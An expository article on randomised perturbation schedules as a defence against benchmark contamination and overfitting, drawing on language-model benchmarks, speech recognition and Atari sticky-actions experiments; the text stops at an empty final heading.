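# Randomised perturbation schedules as a defence against overfitting in model evaluation

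## How a test is overfitted and what a perturbation schedule changes

In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which developers use to compare models. Many benchmarks never change, and many are on the public internet. Overfitting to a test means scoring higher on it through memorising, tuning or selection, without a matching gain in the ability it was designed to measure. One defence is a randomised perturbation schedule, in which the evaluator alters each item at random, within set limits, so that a memorised response no longer fits.

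Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the difficulty to that of assessing two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through every question and the other by using the answer key. An examiner cannot distinguish them by score alone. The problem is harder with an AI model because people outside the developer usually cannot inspect its training data.

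### How a fixed test loses its value

The most direct cause of overfitting is contamination, the presence of test items or close relatives of them in a model's training data. Language models train on enormous amounts of web text, which can include published tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, separate exact contamination, where an item appears word for word, from syntactic contamination, where it appears with different punctuation, synonyms or phrasing. They include reworded copies, though some researchers doubt that these should count, since a model may answer a reworded item by reasoning.

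SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. Each of its 500 coding tasks requires a model to fix a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the fix. The projects and the original human-written fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a probe in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw remembered details out of three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). For some tasks, all three reproduced the human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem. In one example, Gemini did this when given only the task's identification number.

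Such exposure can help a model pass. The hidden tests for one task require a parameter that the problem statement never mentions, but GPT-5.2 mentioned it in its written reasoning, along with roughly when it was added to the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026. The probe does not establish how many points of any score come from exposure, and other work suggests that the amount varies. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models memorised test items but this did not change their answers, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that overlap with training data affects some models more than others and does not necessarily change the order of a leaderboard.

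Angulo and colleagues count five routes by which answers reach a model. Training data may contain the item itself, the document from which someone wrote the item, news of the event that settled the question, or so many similar items that the pattern is familiar. The model may also find the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web. Keeping a test private closes only the first route, the one through the item itself. Randomising the items does not stop a model from looking up or otherwise acquiring answers during the test.

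Developers can also tune a model to the form of a test without training on its questions. Such tuning is unusually easy to see in speech recognition, because some of the answer keys contain mistakes. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open speech models on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings whose reference transcripts often depart from what the speaker said. For example, the transcripts drop the opening "thank you" before "Mr President". A model that writes down what it hears should be marked wrong on these passages. Yet the six models with the lowest error rates, between 5.4 and 5.8% of words, reproduced 18 to 30% of the transcripts' mistakes, while every model with an error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. Many of the models copied fewer of these mistakes when a generic synthetic voice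 read the same sentences. The researchers do not know how this behaviour arose in training. Leaked data would explain it, and so would developers keeping whichever version of a model scored best.

Something similar seems to happen with code. Django, a web framework, supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) built three other kinds of task from the Django code: writing a missing method, finishing a half-written one and repairing a corrupted one. They then tested publicly available models that other teams had trained further on SWE-bench-style bug fixing. These models did little or no better than the models they were trained from, either on the Django tasks or on LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. The extra training may have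 taught the models to find their way around a codebase with tools, a real skill that the new tasks did not test because they were run without tools. Even so, the higher SWE-bench scores did not reflect better programming in general, although developers of such models often present them that way.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides some evidence against assuming that every reported score is inflated. It compared estimates of model capability from benchmarks on which leading laboratories publish scores with estimates from other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant sign that developers optimise for the published ones or report them selectively. The grouping was crude, since a single published score was enough to classify a benchmark as "optimised", and developers could still have tuned heavily on particular tests without producing a detectable effect across the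 field.

Developers can inflate a score without training on the test by trying several models and publishing the best result, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. When the researchers entered the same model twice, it scored 1,052 and 1,069.

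A test can be overfitted without anyone cheating. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that efforts to improve on a popular test gradually favour techniques that suit that test.

### Altering an item

A perturbation is a change to a test input that should not alter which ability is tested. The perturbation family is the set of changes that an evaluator may apply, such as all renamings or all number swaps. A variant is a version of an item altered by changes from this family. The table shows an invented word problem and three variants of it. The problem is in the style of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics questions.

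| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Marta bakes 40 loaves a day. Her staff take 5 home, 7 go to a food bank, and she sells the rest at $4 each. How much does she take in per day? | $112 |
| Paraphrase | Every day, once her staff have taken 5 loaves home and a food bank has collected 7, Marta sells what remains of her 40 loaves for $4 apiece. What are her daily takings? | $112 |
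| New numbers | Marta bakes 55 loaves a day. Her staff take 6 home, 9 go to a food bank, and she sells the rest at $3 each. How much does she take in per day? | $120 |
| Irrelevant clause | Marta bakes 40 loaves a day, 8 of them rye. Her staff take 5 home, 7 go to a food bank, and she sells the rest at $4 each. How much does she take in per day? | $112 |

The variants test for different faults. A model that has stored "$112" and recognises the story will still pass on the paraphrase, because the answer is the same. It will fail on the new numbers unless it has also stored the method (subtract twice, then multiply). The irrelevant clause doesn't change the answer either, but it catches a solver that uses every number in the problem, because that solver subtracts the rye loaves and gets $80.

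How much a family of perturbations may change a question is a matter of judgement. Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Plus*, produced eight variants of each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, including all three kinds in the table. They also added arithmetic steps to some questions and removed a necessary fact from others to see whether the model would point out that it was missing. *GSM-SEM* (2026) points out that many of these changes alter the computation and so require a new correct answer. A question with an extra step may be harder, in which case a lower score is not evidence of memorising. The useful check is fidelity, the share of items on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and the variant.

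Evaluators can produce many variants from a template, a question with blanks for names or numbers. In the bakery problem, the blanks might be the loaves baked (n), the loaves taken home (a), the loaves given away (b) and the price (d), which makes the answer (n − a − b) × d. If n runs from 30 to 60, a and b from 2 to 9 and d from 2 to 5, the template yields 31 × 8 × 8 × 4 = 7,936 questions, even without changing Marta's name. A template also needs conditions to rule out absurd questions. Here, the loaves taken home and given away must total fewer than the loaves baked, which these ranges guarantee. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote 100 such templates from GSM8K questions and generated 50 versions of each, for a total of 5,000 questions.

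A computer fills the blanks with a random generator, and the seed is the number that fixes the generator's output, so that anyone who has it can produce the same variants again. (Several papers also call the original item a seed, which is a different use of the word.)

### The four choices in a schedule

A perturbation schedule is the rule that says what varies, with what probabilities, when the evaluator makes the draw, and who knows the rule.

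A perturbation schedule has to vary whatever the model has overfitted to. Lebryk and colleagues added noise and echo to their parliamentary recordings. The noise stopped some models from copying the transcripts' mistakes, but others kept copying them under both changes. A schedule that varied only the background sound would have passed those models. Changing the speaker's voice revealed more.

A schedule's probabilities determine how widely its variants differ. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a fully specified schedule for coding agents, which are models that work through a codebase with tools. It uses 14 rewritings that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a local variable or swapping the two branches of a condition. For each variant, a program picks three of the 14 with equal probability, which allows 364 combinations. For each of the three,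 it then draws a number between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability, so some variants differ from the original in a few places and others almost everywhere. Within each included file, it rewrites a random 70% of the eligible places. The files that the correct fix must change are always included. Some rewritings also plant dead code containing up to five words drawn from the problem description. The researchers made 20 variants of each task this way.

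An uneven draw wastes much of the variety in a family of variants. If nine draws in ten produce the same variant, a model that has memorised it will usually be tested on it, however many others the family contains.

An evaluator can generate new variants for each evaluation run, called a fresh draw, or use a frozen set, which is generated once and reused by everyone. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their generated questions together with the templates, which makes the results easy to check but also makes the questions available for training. Once published, a frozen set can be overfitted like any other fixed test. For fresh draws, Chen and colleagues propose measuring the collision rate, which is the average overlap between two independently generated versions of a test. If a model has trained on one version, the collision rate indicates how much of the next version it has already seen.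 The evaluator should also choose the family of perturbations before any scoring, as Angulo and colleagues ask, so that nobody can choose the changes by their effect on the result.

Evaluators can keep a test secret to different degrees. They can publish the family of perturbations and their probabilities but withhold the seed until the run is over, so that others can reproduce the test afterwards but nobody can prepare for the exact questions. Stricter evaluators also keep a held-out perturbation type, which they use only for testing and leave out of training and public descriptions. A test also becomes less secret as it is used. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that an evaluator who reaches a model through its developer's online interface risks exposing the questions by sending them.

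### An illustrative model of the expected score

A simple calculation with invented inputs illustrates which part of the problem randomising addresses. Let p be the share of items that a model solves by ability, and let c be the chance that it has memorised the variant it draws. Let t be the carry-over, the advantage that memorising one version of an item gives on other versions. Here t is the chance that a model gets an item right because of another version it has memorised, given that it cannot solve the item by ability and has not memorised the variant it draws.

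The model gets the share p right whatever happens. Of the remaining 1 − p, it has memorised a fraction c and gets those right too. Of the rest, it gets a fraction t right through carry-over. The expected score is therefore

p + (1 − p)[c + (1 − c)t].

Suppose that a model can solve a share p = 0.60 of the items. On a fixed test that has leaked completely, the chance c that it sees a leaked version of an item is 1, so it scores 1.00 even though it cannot solve 40% of the items. Now suppose that each item has 50 equally likely variants, as in GSM-Symbolic, and that one of them has leaked. Then c = 1/50 = 0.02. The score also depends on t, the chance that the leaked variant lets the model answer another variant that it could not otherwise solve. If t = 0, the score is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.608, close to the true 0.60. If t = 0.5, the score is 0.60 + 0.40 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) = 0.804.

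| Situation | c | Score if t = 0 | Score if t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test, fully leaked | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 50 variants, 25 leaked | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 50 variants, one leaked | 0.02 | 0.608 | 0.804 |
| Unlimited variants, one leaked | near 0 | 0.600 | 0.800 |

Randomising lowers c but does not change t. Going from 50 variants to an unlimited supply takes less than a point off the score, and if t = 0.5 the result still overstates ability by 20 points. For such a test the number of variants hardly matters, and the overstatement depends mainly on how different a variant is from the version that leaked. Carry-over between wordings is not always zero. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model, trained on rephrased test items, reached the level of GPT-4. An evaluator can also measure contamination resistance by experiment. This is the share of altered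 items on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the original test, and strong carry-over lowers it.

The model is greatly simplified. It assumes that p is constant across variants, which is true only if fidelity is high. It also assumes that a memorised answer gets used. Where memorised answers can go unused, as in the experiments that *Excess Separability* cites, c should stand for the probability that an answer is both memorised and used. Finally, the model gives an expected score, whereas a developer may publish only the best score from many attempts.

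A developer may also train on the whole family. A model that has practised on thousands of bakery problems from the template may learn the procedure and not need to have memorised any question. In the formula, p rises, but only for that family. If p goes from 0.60 to 0.95 on bakery problems, the score is at least 0.95 even with c and t at zero, and the model may be no better at a question about train timetables. This is a problem only if the evaluator wanted to measure something broader than bakery problems, which is usually the case. Singh and colleagues observed a milder version on Chatbot Arena, where users write new questions every day. Holding the amount of training fixed, they raised the share of Arena data in it from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

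Researchers who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what to do, because they differ over the likely size of t and how well p on a published family indicates ability elsewhere. Some think random variation exposes memorisation, because a memorised answer fits only the version it came from. Others think only new questions protect a test, because too much carries over from an old question to any altered copy. A third group thinks a good score on perturbations known in advance shows little about general robustness, even if the model has memorised none of the items.

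## The case for random perturbation: a memorising agent on Atari games

The clearest evidence that random variation exposes memorisation comes from video games. Since 2013 researchers have tested game-playing programs, called agents, on the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. An agent receives the picture on the screen, chooses one of 18 joystick actions and tries to raise the game's score. Most of these agents learn by trial and error with the score as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning. For several years the environment was very easy to memorise. The researchers who fixed this measured how the fix affected an agent that they knew was memorising.

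### Why the games always repeated

The Atari 2600 had no built-in source of randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how programmers worked around this. Many games used a random number generator with a starting value stored in the cartridge, and advanced it once per frame, even on the title screen. Because players took varying amounts of time to start, the game unfolded differently each time. Other games used the player's moves as the source of randomness. An agent that starts on the same frame and presses the same buttons removes this human variation, and the Arcade Learning Environment contained code to guarantee an identical start.

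Each game was therefore a fixed test, and an agent could do well with an open-loop policy, a sequence of button presses chosen in advance. Researchers wanted to measure closed-loop control, in which the agent chooses each action according to the current state of the game.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had written to exploit this flaw. The Brute keeps a tree of everything that happened in its past games. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is an action together with the picture and points that followed. After each game, the Brute works back along the path it just played and records, at every step, the best total score that any known continuation has reached. In the next game it follows the best path found so far, occasionally taking a random action in case a better path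 exists. It explores less at points it has visited often, which concentrates the search on a few promising lines of play.

Because the game never varies, the Brute needs to try an action only once at a given point to know its result. It uses the screen images only to identify its place in the tree. It does not recognise enemies or missiles, and what it learns at one point does not help it at similar points elsewhere. Even so, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games under an earlier scoring protocol.

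### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues' remedy was to add a small amount of random noise to the controls, a method they call sticky actions. At every frame, the environment has a fixed probability, the stickiness, of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one. They set the stickiness to 0.25.

This is a minor nuisance for an agent that watches the screen. A newly chosen action takes effect at once with probability 0.75, one frame late with probability 0.75 × 0.25, two frames late with probability 0.75 × 0.25², and so on. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds at the console's 60 frames per second. In the experiments, the agents held each choice for five frames, so the noise blocked a choice entirely only about once in a thousand times (0.25⁵).

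The same noise ruins a stored sequence, because every delay shifts the game away from the recorded one. A sequence with 20 changes of action has a 0.75²⁰ chance, or about 0.3%, of running exactly as stored. With 50 changes, the chance is less than one in a million. A five-minute game at this pace involves 3,600 choices.

Machado and colleagues set three requirements for the noise. The most important was that it should not make the games harder, so that algorithms that do not rely on determinism perform as well as before. This is close to fidelity, applied to agents instead of test items. They also wanted the executed action to depend only on the agent's choice and the previously executed action, which keeps the game's hidden state simple. Finally, the noise had to be easy to add without altering the emulator that runs the games.

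Sticky actions are a perturbation schedule that varies the timing of the controls. At every frame, the environment makes a fresh draw and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. The defence works even though this rule is public, because knowing it does not reveal which frames will repeat an action.

### The five-game comparison

Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and two established learning agents on five games, with and without the noise. One, DQN (deep Q-network), is a neural network that learns to play from the pixels. The other combines a learning rule called Sarsa with hand-designed features that describe the relative positions of coloured shapes on the screen. Each agent played for 50 million frames. The figures are average scores over the last 100 games, from 24 separate runs for the Brute and Sarsa and five for DQN, which takes more computation to train.

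| Game | Brute, fixed | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, fixed | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, fixed | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

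On the fixed version of Asterix, the Brute scored nearly twice as much as DQN. With sticky actions, it fell from first place to last and kept under 5% of its score, while DQN kept 89%. The Brute also fell from first to last in Space Invaders. In the other three games, it was already the weakest agent without noise. Memorising works poorly in Freeway, so adding noise revealed almost nothing there.

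Among the learning agents, Sarsa lost about 18% of its score in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, and the second loss (140 points) is larger than the typical variation between runs. The perturbation therefore only approximately met the requirement that it not lower the scores of honest agents. Machado and colleagues then ran both learners on 60 games with sticky actions and compared the scores with published ones. They saw a decline in only three games, Breakout, Gopher and Pong, although the published scores came from somewhat different protocols.

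This experiment avoids most of the doubts about other tests of memorisation. The researchers wrote the Brute, so they knew that it memorised without having to infer it from its scores. The noise only slightly lowered the scores of the two learners, which play by looking at the screen, so it barely changed the difficulty of the games. Without the learners, the Brute's fall from 6,909 to 308 might only have meant that Asterix had become much harder. With language models, outsiders rarely know what a model has memorised, and a variant may be harder than the original question.

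However, the figures come from the last games of training, so all three agents were scored under the same conditions in which they learned. The experiment thus shows that memorising stops working as a way to learn once the game varies. A contaminated language model, by contrast, has already memorised the fixed test before it is given a variant.

### Agents that met the noise only after training

Hausknecht and Stone had run an experiment closer to that situation two years earlier. (Hausknecht is also one of Machado's co-authors.) They took two agents from previous work with HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks. The first had evolved on the deterministic games and was known to memorise sequences of actions. The second had evolved on the same games with a random action on one frame in 200. They tested both agents on 61 games under several kinds of noise, looking for a kind that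 would lower the first agent's scores without lowering the second's.

The memorising agent outscored the robust agent on the unaltered games, but the robust agent scored higher under noise. A random action on one frame in 200 drastically reduced the memorising agent's performance. Randomly repeating the previous action (essentially the same as sticky actions) did just as much damage to it but had very little effect on the robust agent. The robust agent had evolved with random actions, not repeats, so some of its robustness carried over to a new kind of noise. However, random starting positions hurt its performance badly.

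The evidence is weaker than Machado's, because Hausknecht and Stone evaluated each agent once per game at each setting and pooled the results across games. They did find, though, that training under noise lowered the score on the fixed games. A leaderboard based on those games would therefore have ranked the brittle agent higher, and a developer who wanted to lead it would have had a reason to leave the noise out.

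### Why random starting points are not enough

Before sticky actions, the usual remedy was to vary the start of the game. In the most common scheme, the agent did nothing for a random number of frames, often up to 30, before it began to play. Another scheme, random human starts, began the agent's game at a point taken from a recording of a person playing.

Both schemes change only the first state. The game is still deterministic after that, so an algorithm like the Brute can learn a separate sequence for each starting point. A delay of 0 to 30 frames gives only 31 versions of a game to memorise, so in the illustrative model, the chance c that the agent has memorised the version it draws can return to 1. Machado and colleagues say a drawback of both schemes is that Brute-like methods still perform well. In Freeway, the idle frames have no effect.

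Hausknecht and Stone's results don't contradict this, because their memorising agent had evolved with a single starting point and had no chance to learn the others. When they added up to 499 idle frames, its score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it was zero anyway. Random starts can expose an agent that has memorised one version of a game, but they offer much less protection against one that trains on all the versions.

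With human starts, the choice of starting point also affects the scores. A full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points, but an agent that joins late can't earn them all. The evaluator must choose the starting points, which introduces the evaluator's own bias.

Noise that lasts throughout the game stops agents from succeeding by memorisation, but some kinds also unfairly penalise agents that play well without it. One option is to occasionally replace the agent's action with a random one. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and a single wrong hop can send the character over the edge, so a good agent would lose lives for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Sticky actions are less harmful here because the agent can cancel a move by choosing to do nothing before its character reaches the edge, and the cancellation will probably take effect in time. A fixed random delay would not let the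 agent cancel a move this way.

Random frame skips are the closest alternative to sticky actions. In this scheme, used by the toolkit OpenAI Gym, each action lasts for a random number of frames. However, the agent cannot respond to anything that happens while an action is running, and it must use frame skipping whether or not that suits its design. Another drawback is that each new action starts at once, which gives the agent perfect reactions.

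Machado and colleagues also considered, as a source of randomness, the unpredictable communication delays that arise when agent and game run as separate programs, as in Minecraft. These discourage memorisation without any special design, but they differ from one computer to another, so nobody can reproduce the results exactly. If communication is fast enough, the randomness disappears.

### Adoption and its costs

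Sticky actions soon became common. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used them in its experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards, to stop the algorithm from memorising the right sequence of actions. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) released *Dopamine*, a Google Brain research framework that turns them on by default. The published versions of its four agents had all been trained without sticky actions.

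Castro and colleagues found that sticky actions typically lowered scores, though Rainbow seemed to do better with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN with or without the noise. This is weaker evidence than the five-game comparison because no known memoriser took part, so a lower score could reflect some reliance on determinism or a harder game. The ranking of agents also changed in Seaquest, where C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings but IQN led under Dopamine's defaults. Those defaults change several things, including when an episode ends and how often the agent explores, so the noise may not have caused the switch.

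BYOL-Explore is a clearer case of an agent harmed by sticky actions for a reason other than memorisation. It is driven by curiosity and seeks out situations that it predicts badly. In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), it explored Montezuma's Revenge well without sticky actions but made no progress with them when curiosity was its only reward. Adding the game's own points helped only slightly. The agent probably failed because random repeats stay unpredictable however long it plays, so it keeps earning curiosity rewards for noise. A modified version, designed to discount outcomes that nobody could predict, explored most of the rooms with and without sticky actions. So an evaluator cannot assume that every agent that fails under noise was memorising, even when the noise is as mild as sticky actions.

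### Go-Explore and noise announced in advance

Go-Explore, from Uber AI Labs, challenged the defence differently. Its developers openly exploited determinism to memorise a solution, then used further training to make that solution robust to the noise.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) has two phases. In the first, the game is deterministic. The algorithm keeps an archive of distinct situations it has reached, together with the actions that led to each one. It picks a situation, restores the emulator to it, takes random actions from there and adds anything new to the archive. This phase uses no neural network and produces a set of long action sequences, the kind of solution that fails under sticky actions.

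In the second phase, a neural network learns to play from the pixels with random idle frames and sticky actions switched on. It starts near the end of a stored sequence and practises until it matches the stored score. It then starts a little earlier and repeats this until it can play the whole game. The network can depart from the stored sequence as long as it scores as well.

After this retraining, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge under noise, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier learning methods and 34,900 for human experts. Retraining took 4.35 billion frames, while the search took 1.2 billion. Only 40% of retraining attempts succeeded with one stored sequence to learn from, but all five attempts with ten sequences did. In Pitfall, retraining could make sequences robust when they were cut to about half the length, but not the longest ones, possibly because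 the game contains situations that look alike but need different actions.

A later version did better on more games. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) tested it on 11 hard games with sticky actions. The retrained networks matched or beat the deterministic search's score in eight games and fell short in three, most clearly in Gravitar (7,588 against 13,385).

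Some researchers objected that an agent should face noise during training as well as in the test. Ecoffet and colleagues replied in 2019 that training with noise and training without it are different problems, and proposed a separate benchmark for each. A robot may learn in a deterministic simulator, provided that it copes with the real world afterwards, whereas an animal has no simulator to learn in. Their 2020 paper includes a version of Go-Explore that handles noise throughout training, and it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The version that restored the emulator during its search averaged 1,731,645, with the same hand-supplied information about the game. The two methods differ in other ways, but being able to search a deterministic copy was evidently a large advantage.

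Go-Explore's developers knew the form of the noise in advance and trained against it. Whether this counts as overfitting depends on what the noise was for. If the aim was to force agents to respond to the screen, the noise succeeded, because a stored sequence was not enough to pass and a network had to learn to play the game. There is also evidence that the networks learned more than their sequences. The 2019 version, which had extra information about the game during the search, trained its networks on demonstrations that ended after level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge, yet they completed an average of 49.7 levels. The later levels are nearly identical to the third, but the timing of their hazards changes.

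The scores are weaker evidence of general robustness, because the agents faced the same kinds of noise in the test as in training. They show that the agents can cope with mistimed actions and a delayed start, but not how they would do in an altered game. Machado and colleagues had made such games available in 2017, when their new release of the environment gave access to the console's mode and difficulty switches, some of which change how a game behaves. They suggested using these games to study whether skills transfer between similar games, but did not make them part of the standard test.

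## How random variants are made for language models and coding agents

The Atari researchers could disturb the controls without changing the game, but a written question has no controls, so an evaluator must create random variants by altering the question or the material that comes with it. The evaluator then has to know the right answer to the altered version and needs some assurance that it is no harder than the original. The main types of perturbation differ in how well they meet these two requirements.

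| Family | Example | How the evaluator knows the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Which gas do plants absorb?" becomes "Plants take in one gas from the air. Which?" | It should stay the same, and a person or a second model checks the meaning |
| Answer options and layout | Options A to D appear in reverse order | The same option is right, under a new letter |
| Template | The bakery problem gets new numbers | A formula calculates it |
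| Rewritten code | `a < b` becomes `b > a` | The project's own tests still pass |
| Regenerated object | The neurons of a small network change places | Mathematics guarantees the same behaviour |

### Paraphrases

Evaluators usually have a language model write the paraphrases, because rewording thousands of questions by hand takes too long. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) used this method to build C-BOD, an overfitting detector. They applied it to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,079 questions on 57 subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku reworded each question and left the answer options unchanged. OpenAI's o3 then checked whether someone who knew the subject would give both versions the same answer. It flagged 1–2% of the rewordings, which the researchers corrected. They also checked about a fifth of the questions by hand.

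For each model, C-BOD counts the questions that the model gets right only in the original wording (b) and those it gets right only in the new wording (c). It then calculates the statistic for McNemar's test, (b − c)² / (b + c), and labels the model overfitted if the result exceeds 3.84 and b is larger than c. If the wording made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With b = 600 and c = 400, for example, it is 40.

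The researchers tested 32 models. The 27 with public weights lost 2.15% of their correct answers on average, and the loss was significant for 22 of them. The effect is small, since a model scoring 60% would drop to 58.7%. Five GPT models lost between 2.4% and 3.5%. On a second set of rewordings, written by DeepSeek 3, the open models lost 1.87%. These averages are approximate because a few rows of the published results are inconsistent. In one, a model's accuracy rises slightly while its count of correct answers falls by 320.

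McNemar's test does not fully justify C-BOD's label. It can establish that the wording affected the score, but the score may have changed because the new wording is less clear or asks something different. In one published example, the original question divides 7 by the reciprocal of a number, while the rewording divides 7 by the number itself. Cohen-Inger and colleagues also tried GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that they chose partly because models were less likely to have trained on it, and saw similar trends. If rewording also lowers scores there, memorisation is probably not the whole explanation for the losses on MMLU.

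In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. They gave the original and paraphrased questions to 34 models, which had to reply with only an option number. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70–85% of the questions.

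To see how a random schedule would affect scores, the researchers picked one of the six wordings for each question at random and scored the model, repeating this 1,000 times. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the random selections, five scored about the same, and one scored lower. The five weakest models scored about 24% on average, no better than guessing, and had almost identical results on every test. They probably chose the same option whatever the question, in which case a paraphrase could not lower their scores.

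The ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was above 0.9 on all six tests, so fewer than one pair of models in 20 swapped places. A leaderboard can therefore be a fair guide to which model is better even if its scores are too high. The stable ranking also limits what the study can show about memorisation. If some models had gained much more than others from leaked questions, and paraphrasing had removed the gain, the order should have changed. So either the models gained about equally, the paraphrases did not remove much of the gain, or there was little to remove.

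Lunardi and colleagues conjecture that contamination explains part of the fall, because more models tended to lose points on the older tests. The correlation was weak (−0.33), not significant, and based on only six tests. All six were published between 2017 and 2020, so the models could have trained on any of them.

Paraphrases that stray further from the original may lower scores more. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models averaged 61.5% on original questions, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that used indirect references. Two of the models lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o's score did not fall. This is consistent with some models relying on familiar wording, but a model also has to work out what an indirect reference means.

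An average score can hide how many individual answers change when problems are reworded. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) applied 32 kinds of rewording to 500 problems from each of three tests. The rewordings ranged from adding blank space to retelling the problem from the point of view of a chef or a detective. A checking model discarded any version whose correct answer had changed, which left about 20 versions per problem. Phi-4, one of the eight models tested, solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems as originally worded, 99.2% in at least one wording, and only 38.2% in every wording.

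The last figure is less alarming than it looks, because a model that got 95% of all wordings right, with its errors scattered at random, would solve all 20 versions of a problem only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The worst-case score falls as the evaluator adds variants, so it is of little use unless the number of variants is fixed. The average over variants does not have this problem.

Rewording a problem as a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, while adding blank space did this to 11.7%. Largely the same rewordings caused the most errors in each model, even though different companies had trained the models on different data. This suggests that some rewordings are more confusing than others. Rewording also turned many wrong answers into right ones, which would be unexpected if models were succeeding only by recalling the original text. No person checked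 the rewordings or the marking, so some of these changes may be errors by the checking models.

Thakur and colleagues also measured how many variants an evaluator needs. With one variant per problem, they found only 30% of the problems on which the full set changed a model's result. With five variants they found 74%, and with ten they found 93%.

### Answer options and layout

Multiple-choice questions can be varied in other ways. In *PertEval*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested six models on four MMLU subjects, using one paraphrase method and five format changes. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points.

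| Change | Effect on the question | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| New option letters | A, B, C, D become U, V, W, X | −0.6 |
| Reversed options | The text of option A moves to D, and so on | −1.0 |
| Paraphrase | A model rewords the question sentence by sentence | −4.1 |
| New question type | The model judges each option instead of choosing one | −10.8 |
| New punctuation | "A" becomes "A)" | −11.5 |
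| Options first | The options come before the question | −16.4 |

A model that had memorised the correct letter for each question would fail when the options were reversed. Reversing them lowered scores by about one point, so these models had mostly not memorised letters, though they could still have memorised the text of the answers. Adding a bracket after each letter lowered scores far more, but almost all of the loss came from four of the six models. Mistral 7B lost 28 points and GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.4. This suggests that some models had trouble with the format, since adding a bracket removes nothing they might have memorised.

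The researchers checked whether their changes were fair by giving GPT-4 Turbo the original and changed versions of questions that all the models had answered correctly. Most changes made almost no difference, but putting the answer options before the question lowered its score by 5.7 points on average and by 11.5 in world history. That change seems to make questions harder even when the model knows the answer. The check is lenient, because questions that every model gets right are likely to be easy or to have leaked into training data.

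GPT-4 Turbo answered 81.3% of the original questions correctly, but it answered only 55.5% correctly both in their original form and with all the changes applied at once. Li, Hu and colleagues say the original score overestimates the model's knowledge by the difference, 25.8 points. However, a measure that requires two correct answers can never be higher than the original score, and inconsistent answers lower it. The score fell mainly because the model more often chose wrong options along with the right one. They attribute this to rote memorisation of the correct options, but the new question type, which invites a model to accept several options, could produce the same result.

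### Templates and regenerated objects

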